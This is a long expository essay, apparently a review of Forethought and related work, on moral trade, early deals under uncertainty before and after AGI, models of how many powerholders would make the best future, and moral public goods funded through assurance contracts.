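Some deals may need to happen even sooner. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that people can make certain deals only while they don't know who will come out ahead. He compares this to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards no insurer would sell one.

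His main example is a deal between the United States and China during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of gaining a large enough lead to take control of nearly everything. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1. Suppose also that both countries value resources by orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000.

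The gain shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, and once one side has won, it has no reason to share. At even odds, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left over after each side gets the least it would accept. About 6,000 are left over at 90–10 odds, and about 880 at 99–1.

Tomasik's position is compatible with Moorhouse's, although he seems to give the opposite advice. Tomasik would not accept a small share now because he thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a lot. In Moorhouse's model, the odds already include everything the parties know about future growth, so a movement with good prospects could ask for a larger share today.

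The huge gain in this example comes from the assumption that both countries are cautious. With linear values, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units and an even split 5,000, so neither would have a reason to sign. Moorhouse also argues that, whatever the countries' attitudes to risk, if both keep power, people with different values can go on making moral trades, which they could not do if one side took everything.

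Individuals could make early deals too. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Ava and Ben each expect to have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values resources equally either way. So Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory turns out to be correct, and Ava promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, while Ben's expected resources rise from 50 to 50.4. They could agree on the wording of the question in advance and ask an AI system they both trust to settle it.

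These deals would be hard to enforce. No court has authority over both the United States and China. Moorhouse suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win with a single betrayal and each could punish the other's small betrayals. They could also build AI systems that enforce the agreement even against the country that made them. Either side might still develop a decisive technology in secret, but he is more hopeful than not. Courts may also refuse to enforce an individual's promise to hand over future income.

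The bigger worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. Some would accept the risk of losing a bet, then later realise that they should never have made it. Someone who signs an agreement before reflecting also commits their later self, whose values may be quite different. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Mistakes could be even harder to undo if AI does most of the work and people can no longer earn back what they gave away.

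Forethought proposes several safeguards. People might have to pass a test to show that they understand a deal. A court or a later AI system could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew when they made them. Society could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their future resources, and could restrict what people do with their winnings, for example by banning weapons.

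The power to cancel deals is the hardest of these to design. A country that turned out to be winning would have a strong incentive to claim that its promise to share had been a mistake, so the judge would need to tell bad judgement from bad luck. Moorhouse would start with a few of the most promising deals and allow more over time. He considers power-sharing between major countries the most valuable kind of deal, but the hardest to achieve.

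### Whether people would agree to trade

In an early draft, Pelc reports two survey experiments on attitudes to moral trade, with about 4,400 Americans in total. In the first, 2,244 people picked a favourite charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. They then imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and met someone who planned to give $100 to the opposite side. Pelc asked whether they would agree to both give the money to a charity instead. Some respondents considered donations to the Democrats or Republicans, and others to groups for or against abortion rights.

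For party donations, 86.2% said they would accept the deal. For abortion, 73% did.

Pelc designed the second experiment to make the deal less attractive. He ran it in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign with 2,139 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. The money would now go to public parks, which he expected people to feel less strongly about. About 83% still agreed. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones, at 78% against 88%. Whether the other person was a moderate or a committed opponent made almost no difference.

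No money changed hands in either experiment, so respondents only had to give up an imaginary donation, which is easy to do. Many may never have planned to give to a political cause. Real donors probably have stronger views than the average respondent, and people with strong views were less willing to trade. The results show that most people don't find the idea repellent, but they are weak evidence about how many would keep such a deal.

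Pelc also asked people in the first experiment for their main reason to hesitate. For party donations, 27% said they did not trust Taylor to keep the deal, while 18% chose a moral objection, either that people should not make deals over moral or political beliefs or that the deal would betray their own. For abortion, 23% chose distrust and 29% chose a moral objection. People may be more likely to see the trade itself as wrong when they take the issue more seriously.

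Some respondents first read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes. This made them less willing to accept the deal, although Pelc had expected it to make the deal seem more normal. The effect was stronger among people who judge acts mainly by moral rules and absent among those who judge them mainly by their results. Pelc's tables show a weak association between focusing on results and openness to moral trade in the first experiment and none in the second, although his introduction says that people who focus on results are significantly more open to it on every issue. He also tested whether a completed trade made people less hostile to the other party and found no significant change.

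### Values that are not for sale

Some people think certain values should never be bargained over. Psychologists call these sacred values, and studies by Philip Tetlock and others have found that an offer of money can make people less willing to compromise on them. If many parties in a future with diverse values felt this way about what matters most to them, trade might be limited to things they cared about less.

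Tomasik replies that people are more willing to compromise on a sacred value in return for another sacred value than for money. A person who would be insulted by an offer of cash for their vote might still exchange it for a vote somewhere else. Ord suggests that traders could use a special currency that buys only moral services, so that nobody has to put a dollar price on their principles. In Pelc's experiments, large majorities agreed to give up a political donation if the other side did the same. But he never offered anyone a personal payment, so his results don't show how much it mattered that the deal was a swap.

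A stricter version of the objection is that people should do the right thing for the right reason, and Paul does not. Ord points out that societies threaten murderers with prison, which gives people a selfish reason not to kill. Few people think the threat is worthless just because fear of prison is all that stops some would-be murderers. Even someone who believes good motives are essential can think it better that fewer animals suffer, and Paul may come to care about animals after years of acting as if he did.

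The best reply is that people who would accept nothing in return for allowing a wrong can still offer something to prevent it. Suppose a group believes that nobody should ever own a conscious mind. It could not accept any number of galaxies in return for letting others own minds, but it could offer some of its own galaxies to people who want to own minds if they promise not to. Some members might feel that rewarding people for not doing wrong implies that they had a right to do it. Those members would have to decide whether refusing the deal is worth the additional slavery that would result.

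This reply fails when two groups hold opposite absolute values about the same thing. If one group believes that a certain planet must remain untouched and the other believes that God commands them to build there, neither can accept anything in return for giving way. They could still trade over every other planet.

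## How much trade adds, and how many parties it takes

For someone with linear values, sharing power among many people instead of giving it all to one does not by itself raise the expected score of the future. If a future with shared power does better on average, it is because people trade.

### Sharing power without trade

Suppose a fraction p of people hold a certain linear view, and that by this view everyone else would waste whatever they controlled. If a random person becomes the single ruler, the future scores 1 when that person holds the view and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is p. If everyone instead gets an equal share of the resources and nobody trades, people who hold the view control a fraction p of the resources, so the future scores p for certain. If 1% of people hold the view, the expected score is 0.01 either way.

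The same is true for any number of rulers in between. With 100 random rulers who each control a hundredth of the resources, there is a 37% chance that none of them holds the view and a 26% chance that at least two do. Having more rulers makes the outcome more predictable, but the average score is still 0.01.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that a small group of rulers is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. A reader called OscarD replied, in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), that a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually large share of such people. Concentrating power is therefore worse on average only if each extra bit of power in good hands does less good than the last, so that 10% of all power does less than ten times as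 much good as 1%. MacAskill answered that this was the argument they had meant to make.

Trade can make an equal division of resources better than giving everything to a randomly chosen ruler. Suppose that people with 1% of the resources can make deals that raise the future's score, by their own view, from 0.01 to 0.1. An equal division then scores 0.1. A random ruler still has an expected score of 0.01, because these people have only a 1% chance of ruling and would otherwise have nothing to trade.

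Satiable values can have the same effect even without trade. If a thousandth of all resources is enough to raise a view's score to 0.9, people who hold that view and control 1% of the resources can reach that score on their own. Under a random ruler, they would have a 1% chance of getting what they want, unless a ruler with other values chose to leave them something.

### Deals with people who are easily satisfied

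Trade adds most when one side has linear values and the other has satiable ones. Forethought imagines a society in which most people would be content with a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. The future is then close to the best it could be by the majority's values. The utilitarians give up only one galaxy in 20 billion, so they get almost all the value they could have had. This makes the two views resource-compatible.

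In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) put rough numbers on a similar division. They consider digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, and compare three policies:

- Humans get everything.
- The digital minds get everything.
- The digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian would think that giving digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, this split might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because 0.01% of such a rich economy would still be far more than humanity has today. So both sides have reason to make the split more likely and to make it less likely that either side gets everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be harder to make the arrangement last, since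 one side might later disregard the other's interests. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds who are motivated to protect the arrangement.

The majority's reason to accept the deal in Forethought's example is less obvious. Suppose the utilitarians are 1% of the population and everyone starts with an equal claim on every galaxy. The utilitarians could offer their 1% of the Milky Way in return for everyone else's claims to the rest of the universe. The majority should accept if it has some use for the last 1% of the Milky Way and none for other galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine such bargaining happening before people have settled much of space, so the parties would exchange claims and options on resources that nobody has reached yet.

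A majority that already had everything it wanted would have no reason to trade the distant galaxies to the utilitarians. It might give them away, since it has no use for them, but it might also leave them empty, or refuse because it dislikes what the utilitarians plan to do there. So the utilitarians need partners who still want something, even if only a little more space near home or a promise that nobody will create suffering in the distant galaxies.

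People with satiable values may also prefer safe resources nearby to distant ones that might be occupied. Forethought infers that they would trade most of their resources to people with linear values, who are more willing to take such risks.

People with unusual values can also pay others to use their resources differently. Suppose most people run their economy on digital workers and care little about how those workers feel. If a small design change would make the workers much happier, a minority that cares could pay for it, and the majority would keep nearly all the output it wanted. Forethought thinks a minority could achieve a lot this way whenever the change it wants is cheap.

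These deals depend on most people staying easy to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse list three big challenges for trade, the first being that many groups might start to value resources linearly once they are rich. People bargaining now might be content with what matters most to them at the moment, but if they waited until they were very rich, they might want the distant galaxies too.

### Deals between people who want everything

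Two groups with linear values can't both be content with part of the universe, but they can gain from trade if they find a hybrid good. In Forethought's example, hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

Suppose two groups each control half of the resources, and neither sees any value in what the other would do alone. If each group gives a score of 1 to a future where all resources go to its own ideal use, each scores the future without a deal at 0.5. If they instead put everything into a hybrid good that each considers h times as good as its ideal use of the same resources, both score the future at h. Both gain if h is above 0.5, but even a perfect hybrid, with h equal to 1, only doubles their scores. Forethought reaches the same limit by supposing that each of two parties gets 99.999% of the value it could possibly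 get from both parties' galaxies.

Real hybrids might fall far short of this. If the most blissful possible mind is very simple, it may have no room for wisdom. A mind with room for both might produce only a hundredth as much bliss from the same resources. The hedonists would then score the hybrid at 0.01 and do much better to keep their half.

Forethought's limit assumes that the two sides start with equal resources. A small group can gain by a larger factor if the hybrid is good enough. Suppose the hedonists control 99% of the resources, the lovers of wisdom control 1%, and the hybrid is worth 0.9 on both views. The lovers of wisdom could hand over their 1% if the hedonists agreed to use a tenth of everything for the hybrid. The hedonists would break even, losing 0.01 by using the hybrid on that tenth and gaining 0.01 from the additional resources. The smaller group's score would rise from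 0.01 to 0.09. The hedonists would presumably hold out for a better deal, so 0.09 is the most the smaller group could hope for.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest measuring gains from trade by how many more resources each party would have needed to do equally well without trading. By this measure, the lovers of wisdom gain the equivalent of another 8% of the universe. But they would still consider more than nine-tenths of the attainable value lost. A group that starts with very little can gain enormously from trade and still achieve only a small share of the value it considers attainable.

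Adding more parties raises the limit on gains from trade but makes a good hybrid harder to find. If 100 groups each control 1% of the resources, each scores the future at 0.01 without trade. They could all gain a hundredfold only if one use of resources were nearly ideal on all 100 views, and Forethought doesn't expect such a use to exist in most cases. A use worth 0.1 on every view would still give everyone a tenfold gain, so when there are many groups, they may want to pool resources for things that each values only a little.

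Having more possible partners may also help people with linear values. In the forum discussion with OscarD, Moorhouse suggested that someone who can choose among many partners has more chances to find a good deal than someone with only a few, though he said he hadn't thought this through and could be wrong. The limit of two still applies to any pair of equally rich traders, but a person with many potential partners can look for the one whose values fit best with their own.

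People may gain more from trading with someone whose values are less similar to their own, a pattern Forethought calls a "narcissism of small differences". Annie and Bob worship different gods, so any resources that serve one god can't serve the other. If they split the universe 50–50, each values the result at 0.5, and any other split makes one of them worse off. Annie and Claudia, the environmentalist, might do better by creating communities that worship in unspoiled forests. If both valued that outcome at 0.8, each would gain 0.3 compared with an even split.

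Similar values hinder trade only when they require people to use the same things in incompatible ways. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of the best experience might find one that each considers 95% as good as their own favourite. They would also have less to lose without trade. If each thought the other's ideal was 90% as good as their own, splitting resources evenly between the two ideals would already give each of them 95%, and the compromise would add nothing.

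### A model with many powerholders

Each person's chance of finding an easily satisfied partner depends on how many people have power and what they want. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses a simple model, which MacAskill suggested, to estimate how many powerholders would be best. It divides them into three types:

- Holders of the right view want to fill as much of the universe as possible with varied, flourishing beings.
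- Rivals also have linear values, but want something incompatible. For example, they might want to keep space untouched or fill it with copies of themselves.
- Easily satisfied people care about the Milky Way and perhaps its neighbours, and have little interest in the rest.

"The right view" means the view the essay's author would endorse on reflection, which the author assumes is linear. Readers with different linear values can substitute their own.

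The powerholders buy space resources at auction. Easily satisfied people bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but everything further away stays cheap. Holders of the right view and their rivals buy the distant galaxies. If there are B holders of the right view and R rivals, and the two groups are equally rich on average, the future scores B/(B + R).

Suppose each of N powerholders has a probability p of holding the right view and a probability q of being a rival. The chance that all N are easily satisfied is (1 − p − q)^N. In that case, nobody wants the distant galaxies and the future scores zero. If at least one powerholder does want them, the holders of the right view will get p/(p + q) of them on average, because this is the chance that any given buyer is of the right kind. The expected score is therefore:

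p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

Forethought illustrates the model with one holder of the right view and one rival in every 10,000 people. The formula then gives these results:

| Number of powerholders | Chance that someone wants the distant galaxies | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

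With one powerholder, the expected score is p, the same as for the random ruler. Without trade, it would stay at 0.0001 however many people held power. It rises to 0.50 entirely because easily satisfied people are willing to let others have the distant galaxies for little in return.

Up to a few thousand powerholders, each additional person mainly adds another chance of including someone who holds the right view. Beyond about 100,000, there will almost certainly be several such people and several rivals, so adding more makes the result more predictable but barely changes the average. Even with 10,000 powerholders, there is a 37% chance that none of them holds the right view, in which case the future scores zero.

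### How common the different values are

These results depend on p and q, which nobody has measured. Forethought estimates p by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to use most of their resources for doing as much good as they can. Of those, 10–50% might reflect in the right way. Of those who do both, 1–100% might start with the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one in a million people today is still about 8,000 people.

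Forethought thinks q could plausibly be similar to p, because rivals, like holders of the right view, care about distant galaxies and can use enormous amounts of resources. If q is within a factor of 10 to 1,000 of p, Forethought estimates that each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about as much value as the last, up to 100,000 or a million people. If the lowest plausible value of q is well above that of p, the benefits stop sooner, at about 1/q powerholders.

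Suppose p is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 1 in a million and 1 in 4, and that q equals p. The expected score is then about 0.09 with 10 powerholders, 0.18 with 100, 0.27 with 1,000, 0.37 with 10,000 and 0.50 with a million. The gains up to 10,000 come in roughly equal steps because each tenfold increase in powerholders brings in cases where the right view is ten times rarer. A single random ruler has an expected score of 0.02, almost all of it from the chance that the right view is quite common.

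Forethought accepts that easily satisfied people might become rarer as people reflect and grow richer. If more than 10% of powerholders are rivals, a few people devoted to the right view no longer add much.

Forethought's earlier guess in *Convergence and Compromise* is roughly on that boundary. The guess was that if 1 in 1,000 people are altruistic, they would make up about 1 in 100 of the people with roughly linear values, which implies that about a tenth of all people have such values. If every altruist held the right view, the model's score would level off at 0.01. This is ten times what a random ruler would achieve, but it leaves 99% of the attainable value unrealised. Altruists disagree with one another, so the true score would probably be lower.

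The model also leaves out weak preferences about distant galaxies. Suppose there are 10,000 powerholders with equal wealth. One holds the right view, one is a rival, and the other 9,998 have nearly everything they want but would each spend 1% of their wealth to keep distant space untouched. Together they would spend about 100 times as much as the holder of the right view, who would then get about 1% of the distant galaxies instead of half. So the holder of the right view gets a large share only if the people who care little about distant space also spend little on it in total.

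### Destructive powerholders

Adding more powerholders also raises the chance that one of them would destroy most of the future's value. Forethought gives the example of someone who values spreading through space as fast as possible and starts a wasteful race for resources. Another person might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. A ruthless person might threaten to trigger it to extort concessions from the others.

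Forethought adds destroyers to the model and assumes that a single one reduces the future's score to zero. When there are few powerholders, a destroyer hardly matters, because the score is probably close to zero anyway. When there are many, at least one of them probably already has the right view, so each additional powerholder adds little value but might be a destroyer.

The author's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, with each factor of ten equally likely. On this assumption, adding powerholders is worthwhile up to about 10,000 and harmful after that. The best number of powerholders does not depend very strongly on how common destroyers are. If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, the best number is about 5,500 when destroyers are also 1 in 10,000, and about 50,000 when they are 1 in 100 million. But the score at the best number changes a lot,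 from 0.19 to 0.50.

The author gives this risk less weight than the benefits of diversity, because one person is rather unlikely to be able to do so much damage. The other powerholders could probably foresee the danger and might, for example, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. The risk would be greater if people had already spread out across space, where one of them could prepare in secret.

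A bigger problem may be people who want to create bad things rather than destroy good ones. The model treats rivals as harmless, but a sadist with linear values could also acquire distant galaxies while giving up little in return. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people are such sadists and the worst use of a galaxy is as bad as the best use is good. With p and q at 1 in 10,000 and many powerholders, the expected score falls from 0.50 to 0.43. If the worst use is instead 100 times as bad, the expected score is about −4.3.

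Under the same assumptions, a random ruler would have an expected score of about −0.0009. Trade lets powerholders acquire galaxies for little in return, which magnifies bad aims by as much as good ones, so someone who thinks the bad would outweigh the good under a random ruler should expect trade to make things much worse. The other powerholders could prevent this by refusing to sell to sadists, though the model doesn't include this. People who are easily satisfied but hate cruelty would have good reason to refuse.

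In his reply to OscarD, Moorhouse raised a related concern about people with satiable values. Having many powerholders appeals to them partly because a small share of power in good hands is enough to achieve most of what they want. But people who put a limit on how much good things matter usually don't put an equally low limit on how much bad things matter. If there are particular ways to create a lot of harm, expected harm could grow with the number of powerholders, just as expected good does.

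### Whether powerholders would reflect better together

The model so far assumes that each powerholder's values develop separately. Forethought argues that a more diverse group might also reflect better. A dictator who seizes power alone may have no one who dares to disagree, and a small group with one ideology, such as officials from a single government, could also lack dissent. Powerful people with different views could argue with one another as equals.

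Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100, or the number of like-minded groups from one to several. For example, a joint coup by an AI company and a government might be less bad in this respect than a coup by either alone. But there would be little benefit if each powerholder retreated to a circle of friends and flattering AI systems instead of spending time with the others.

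Having more powerholders might also help by including someone whose unusual values contain an important insight. Perhaps most people care mainly about conscious experience, but would want to pursue some entirely different kind of good if they knew about it. A powerholder who already cared about that good could use AI systems to develop the strongest version of this view and then persuade the others. People without power could try to do the same, but they might lack access to advanced AI, or be afraid to push too hard because they depend on the powerful.

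A single very curious powerholder could make most of these advocates unnecessary. This person might ask AI systems to make the best case for every known human value system, invent millions of new ones, and look for ideas that other powerholders would accept. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so a group of about 10,000 would probably include at least one.

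The size of these benefits depends on how far values converge. If people can recognise a good moral argument when they hear it, better discussion could persuade rivals of the right view, which would raise p and lower q in the model. If reflection leads people to different values, better reflection only helps them work out what they want, and they would still be rivals.

OscarD suggested that a minority who look for moral truth could slowly influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse worried that worse moral views might spread more easily, even among people who reason very well. OscarD granted that ideas can spread without being true, but hoped that if some people kept looking for the truth, they would still push society towards it, unless false ideas were systematically more persuasive.

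### People who take power together

Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million. The upper end is that high partly because larger groups can jointly fund goods that everyone values a little, a benefit Forethought expects to grow until there are about a million people. It concludes that preventing small groups from using AI to seize power is particularly important, because going from 10 powerholders to 10,000 makes a large difference in these models. Going from a million to a billion makes almost none, so growing wealth inequality looks like a smaller concern.

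The author considers the range provisional and thinks the best number is probably higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the fact that people often gain it illegitimately, and its tendency to go to people with worse values than average. The case for diversity is probably also stronger if the right view has diminishing returns. The results also depend on what technology allows and how the powerholders govern themselves. For example, large numbers of people might be unable to coordinate their deals.

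The most serious limitation is the assumption that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. People who seize power together usually have a lot in common. Employees who took over the world from inside an AI company would probably have similar backgrounds, know one another well and share many ideas. Forethought thinks the problem is worst for small groups and less serious when power passes to a broad class of people, such as everyone who owns a lot of capital.

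The effect could be very large. Suppose 1,000 people take power, but they come from ten close circles of 100, and everyone within a circle thinks alike. They count as only ten people in the model. With p and q at 1 in 10,000, the expected score is 0.001 instead of 0.09. A like-minded group could do better if its members were unusually likely to hold the right view, but every group that tried to take power would presumably believe this about its own members.

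## Moral public goods: things many people value a little

Auctioning off distant galaxies helps only if most powerholders have little use for them. If most people have linear values and each wants something different, nobody will give up galaxies for little in return, and a hybrid good that suits thousands of views probably doesn't exist. Such people could still gain by pooling resources for something each values a little.

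A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives relieving poverty in distant countries and ending factory farming as examples. People who pay nothing can be just as glad of these outcomes as people who pay, so everyone is tempted to let others pay.

### From poor relief to distant galaxies

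Forethought traces the idea of moral public goods, which predates the term, to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he was "benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". He thought everyone might be willing to help the poor if everyone else did, but less willing without that assurance. In his view, public pressure could provide the assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

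Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, built an economic model on the same idea. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Moving some money from Mutt to Jeff can leave both better off, so an economist can recommend it without weighing one man's welfare against the other's. With only two people, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. In a large population, each rich person can be tempted to let the others pay, and Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this temptation may be the reason for having a government.

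The term comes from *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020), which imagines a kingdom of 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants put together. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. So a noble values giving a dollar away only a hundredth as much as keeping it.

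A tax that takes a dollar from every noble is a much better deal. Each noble loses one dollar but values the $1,000 that goes to the peasants ten times as much. Although none of them would give anything alone, they would all vote for the tax. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, argues that redistribution can benefit everyone even if people give a stranger's wellbeing only 0.00001 times the weight of their own.

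### A million people with a galaxy each

Forethought applies this reasoning to space. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with a private good that only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or with a shared good that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone's values are linear, and each person values a galaxy of their own private good a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good.

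Suppose a million people control one galaxy each. To each person, a galaxy devoted to their private good is worth 1 unit, and a galaxy devoted to the shared good is worth 0.001. If everyone pursues their private good, each person gets 1 unit. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000 units. The agreement makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own values without requiring anyone to become less selfish.

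The gain depends on how many people take part. Call the number of people N and the weight each puts on the shared good m, which is 0.001 here. Each person who joins gives up one galaxy of their private good and gets N galaxies of the shared good, worth N × m. The deal is therefore worth making only if N × m is at least 1, which here takes at least 1,000 people.

Nobody knows what m would be. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought assumes that m is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between one in a million and 1. On this assumption, 1,000 powerholders have a 50% chance of being enough for a deal, and a million are always enough. The essay argues that m is unlikely to be much lower, partly because a preference that weak is hard to tell apart from no preference at all. According to the February paper, however, it is quite plausible that people will value private goods thousands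 or millions of times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions. If m were one in a billion, a million powerholders would be far too few.

The thousandfold gain also looks smaller as a share of attainable value. For each of the million people, the best feasible future has their own private good in every galaxy and is worth a million units. They get 0.000001 of that value without the deal and 0.001 with it. More generally, the deal raises each person's share from 1/N to m, so it cannot take anyone above m.

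However, someone might want a galaxy full of copies of themselves without thinking it would make the world better. If they judge the future only by the shared good, they score it 0 without the deal and 1 with it. Forethought's hope that these deals could produce a near-best future depends on judging the future this way.

### Spending under three arrangements of power

A more detailed example in the same paper compares one ruler with a large population. It adds a third kind of spending, on basics such as food and shelter, which matter a great deal at first and then less and less. Each person's satisfaction is:

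√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basics, y is what they spend on their private good, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

An extra dollar on the private good always adds 0.025. An extra dollar on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 once x reaches $400. So a person acting alone spends $400 on basics and the rest on their private good. They never buy the shared good, because a dollar of it adds only 0.000000000005.

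A single ruler would therefore spend $400 on basics and nearly $100 trillion on private projects. If 10 billion people had $10,000 each and acted separately, each would spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on their private good.

Now suppose they all agree to spend the same amount on the shared good. For each dollar one person gives, every other person also gives a dollar, so $10 billion goes to the shared good. This adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to that person's satisfaction, which is twice what a dollar spent on their private good would add. Once x reaches $100, another dollar spent on basics would add no more than this, since 1/(2√100) is 0.05. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

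| Who decides | Basics | Private goods | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordinating raises spending on the shared good from nothing to 99% of the total, but it makes each person only about twice as well off, with a value of 505 under the formula instead of 260 when they act separately.

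Small changes in the number of people can also reverse the result. Each person values their private good 5 billion times as much as the shared one, so the deal needs at least 5 billion people. With the same $100 trillion between them, 4 billion people would spend nothing on the shared good even if they could coordinate perfectly, while 6 billion would spend about $98 trillion on it.

Forethought infers that it may not matter much how selfish people are, as long as enough of them care at least a little about the same thing. What that thing is would matter far more, because nearly all resources could go to it.

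### When one ruler funds more

These all-or-nothing results come from linear values. Forethought also considers people for whom each extra unit of either good is worth less than the one before. Coordination still helps, but spreading power among people who can't coordinate reduces spending on the shared good. A ruler with a whole universe runs out of valuable private projects and turns to other aims, whereas many people dividing the same universe each have a smaller share and more unmet private desires.

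Suppose each person's satisfaction is √x + 0.1√g, where x is what they spend on their private good and g is the total spent on the shared good. By Forethought's equations, a single ruler would put about 1% of all resources into the shared good. If 10,000 people split the resources equally and acted separately, together they would put in about a millionth. If they coordinated, they would put in about 99%.

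One ruler can give more to a shared good than many people would, even if those people coordinate. Forethought's example is a private good that people want only up to a fixed amount. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and each person wants one for themselves, has no private use for a second, and values a galaxy devoted to the shared good 0.005 times as much as their own. A single ruler would keep one galaxy and devote 999 to the shared good. A hundred people would keep one each, leaving 900 for the shared good, because even if they all agreed to give up their galaxies, each would gain only 100 × 0.005, or 0.5 times what their own galaxy was worth to them.

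With more than 200 people, coordination would be worthwhile, and people would devote all 1,000 galaxies to the shared good. The ruler's advantage in the smaller group is also tiny unless people want a lot for themselves, because even giving everyone alive a star system would use almost none of the available resources.

Many people today seem instead to spend a roughly fixed share of their income on helping others, however much good the money can do. Forethought points out that people very rarely start giving much more when they learn that some charities do far more good than they had thought. If everyone always spent 5% on the shared good, it would get 5% of all resources whether a single ruler or many people controlled them, and whether or not those people coordinated.

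A person might spend this way if one part of them cared about private goods, another part cared about shared ones, and the two bargained over the budget. Forethought shows that if the two parts bargained as equals and had similarly shaped preferences, they would always divide the money in the same proportions. But if the private part had diminishing returns and the other part had linear values, the share spent on the shared good would grow as the person got richer. People who give a fixed share today might therefore give a larger one after becoming millions of times richer.

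Christiano doubts that any fixed weight describes how people treat strangers. Someone who never gives to effective charities would have to care about themselves more than ten million times as much as about a stranger. But someone who cared about strangers even slightly more than that would care about the rest of the world more than 100 times as much as about themselves, and would gladly sacrifice their own future to make everyone else's life slightly better. Most people seem to fit neither description. Christiano suggests that they give to distant strangers as they might give to a local park, to do their part in a joint project. If so, present-day giving is weak evidence about m.

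### Why people would not simply sign up

Even when everyone would gain from a deal, each person has a reason to stay out of it. Suppose that 999,999 of the million galaxy owners have agreed to fund the shared good. The last owner gets 1,000 units by joining but 1,000.999 by refusing, with 999.999 coming from everyone else's galaxies and 1 from their own. Every owner has the same incentive, but if they all refuse, each gets only 1 unit.

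Suppliers of some public goods can charge the people who use them. Lighthouses, for example, may once have drawn on fees from ships that entered the harbour. But a supplier can't charge people for being glad that a distant civilisation is flourishing, because it can't stop them from being glad if they don't pay.

An assurance contract is meant to solve the problem by committing people to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, nobody can gain by refusing, since one refusal cancels the deal. But this also makes the contract fragile. If each of a million people had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, perhaps by mistake, the contract would have only a 37% chance of success.

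A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can take effect even if some refuse, but then each person can hope that it will succeed without them. Forethought models this with 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays a dollar and everyone gets at least $9 of value. If exactly 899 others sign, a person gains $8 by signing too. If 900 others have already signed, signing costs a dollar and adds only one cent of value for the signer.

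A person's signature changes the outcome only if exactly 899 others sign. If everyone has the same chance of signing, these incentives balance when that chance is about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. Nobody signing is also a stable outcome, because one signature alone would achieve nothing.

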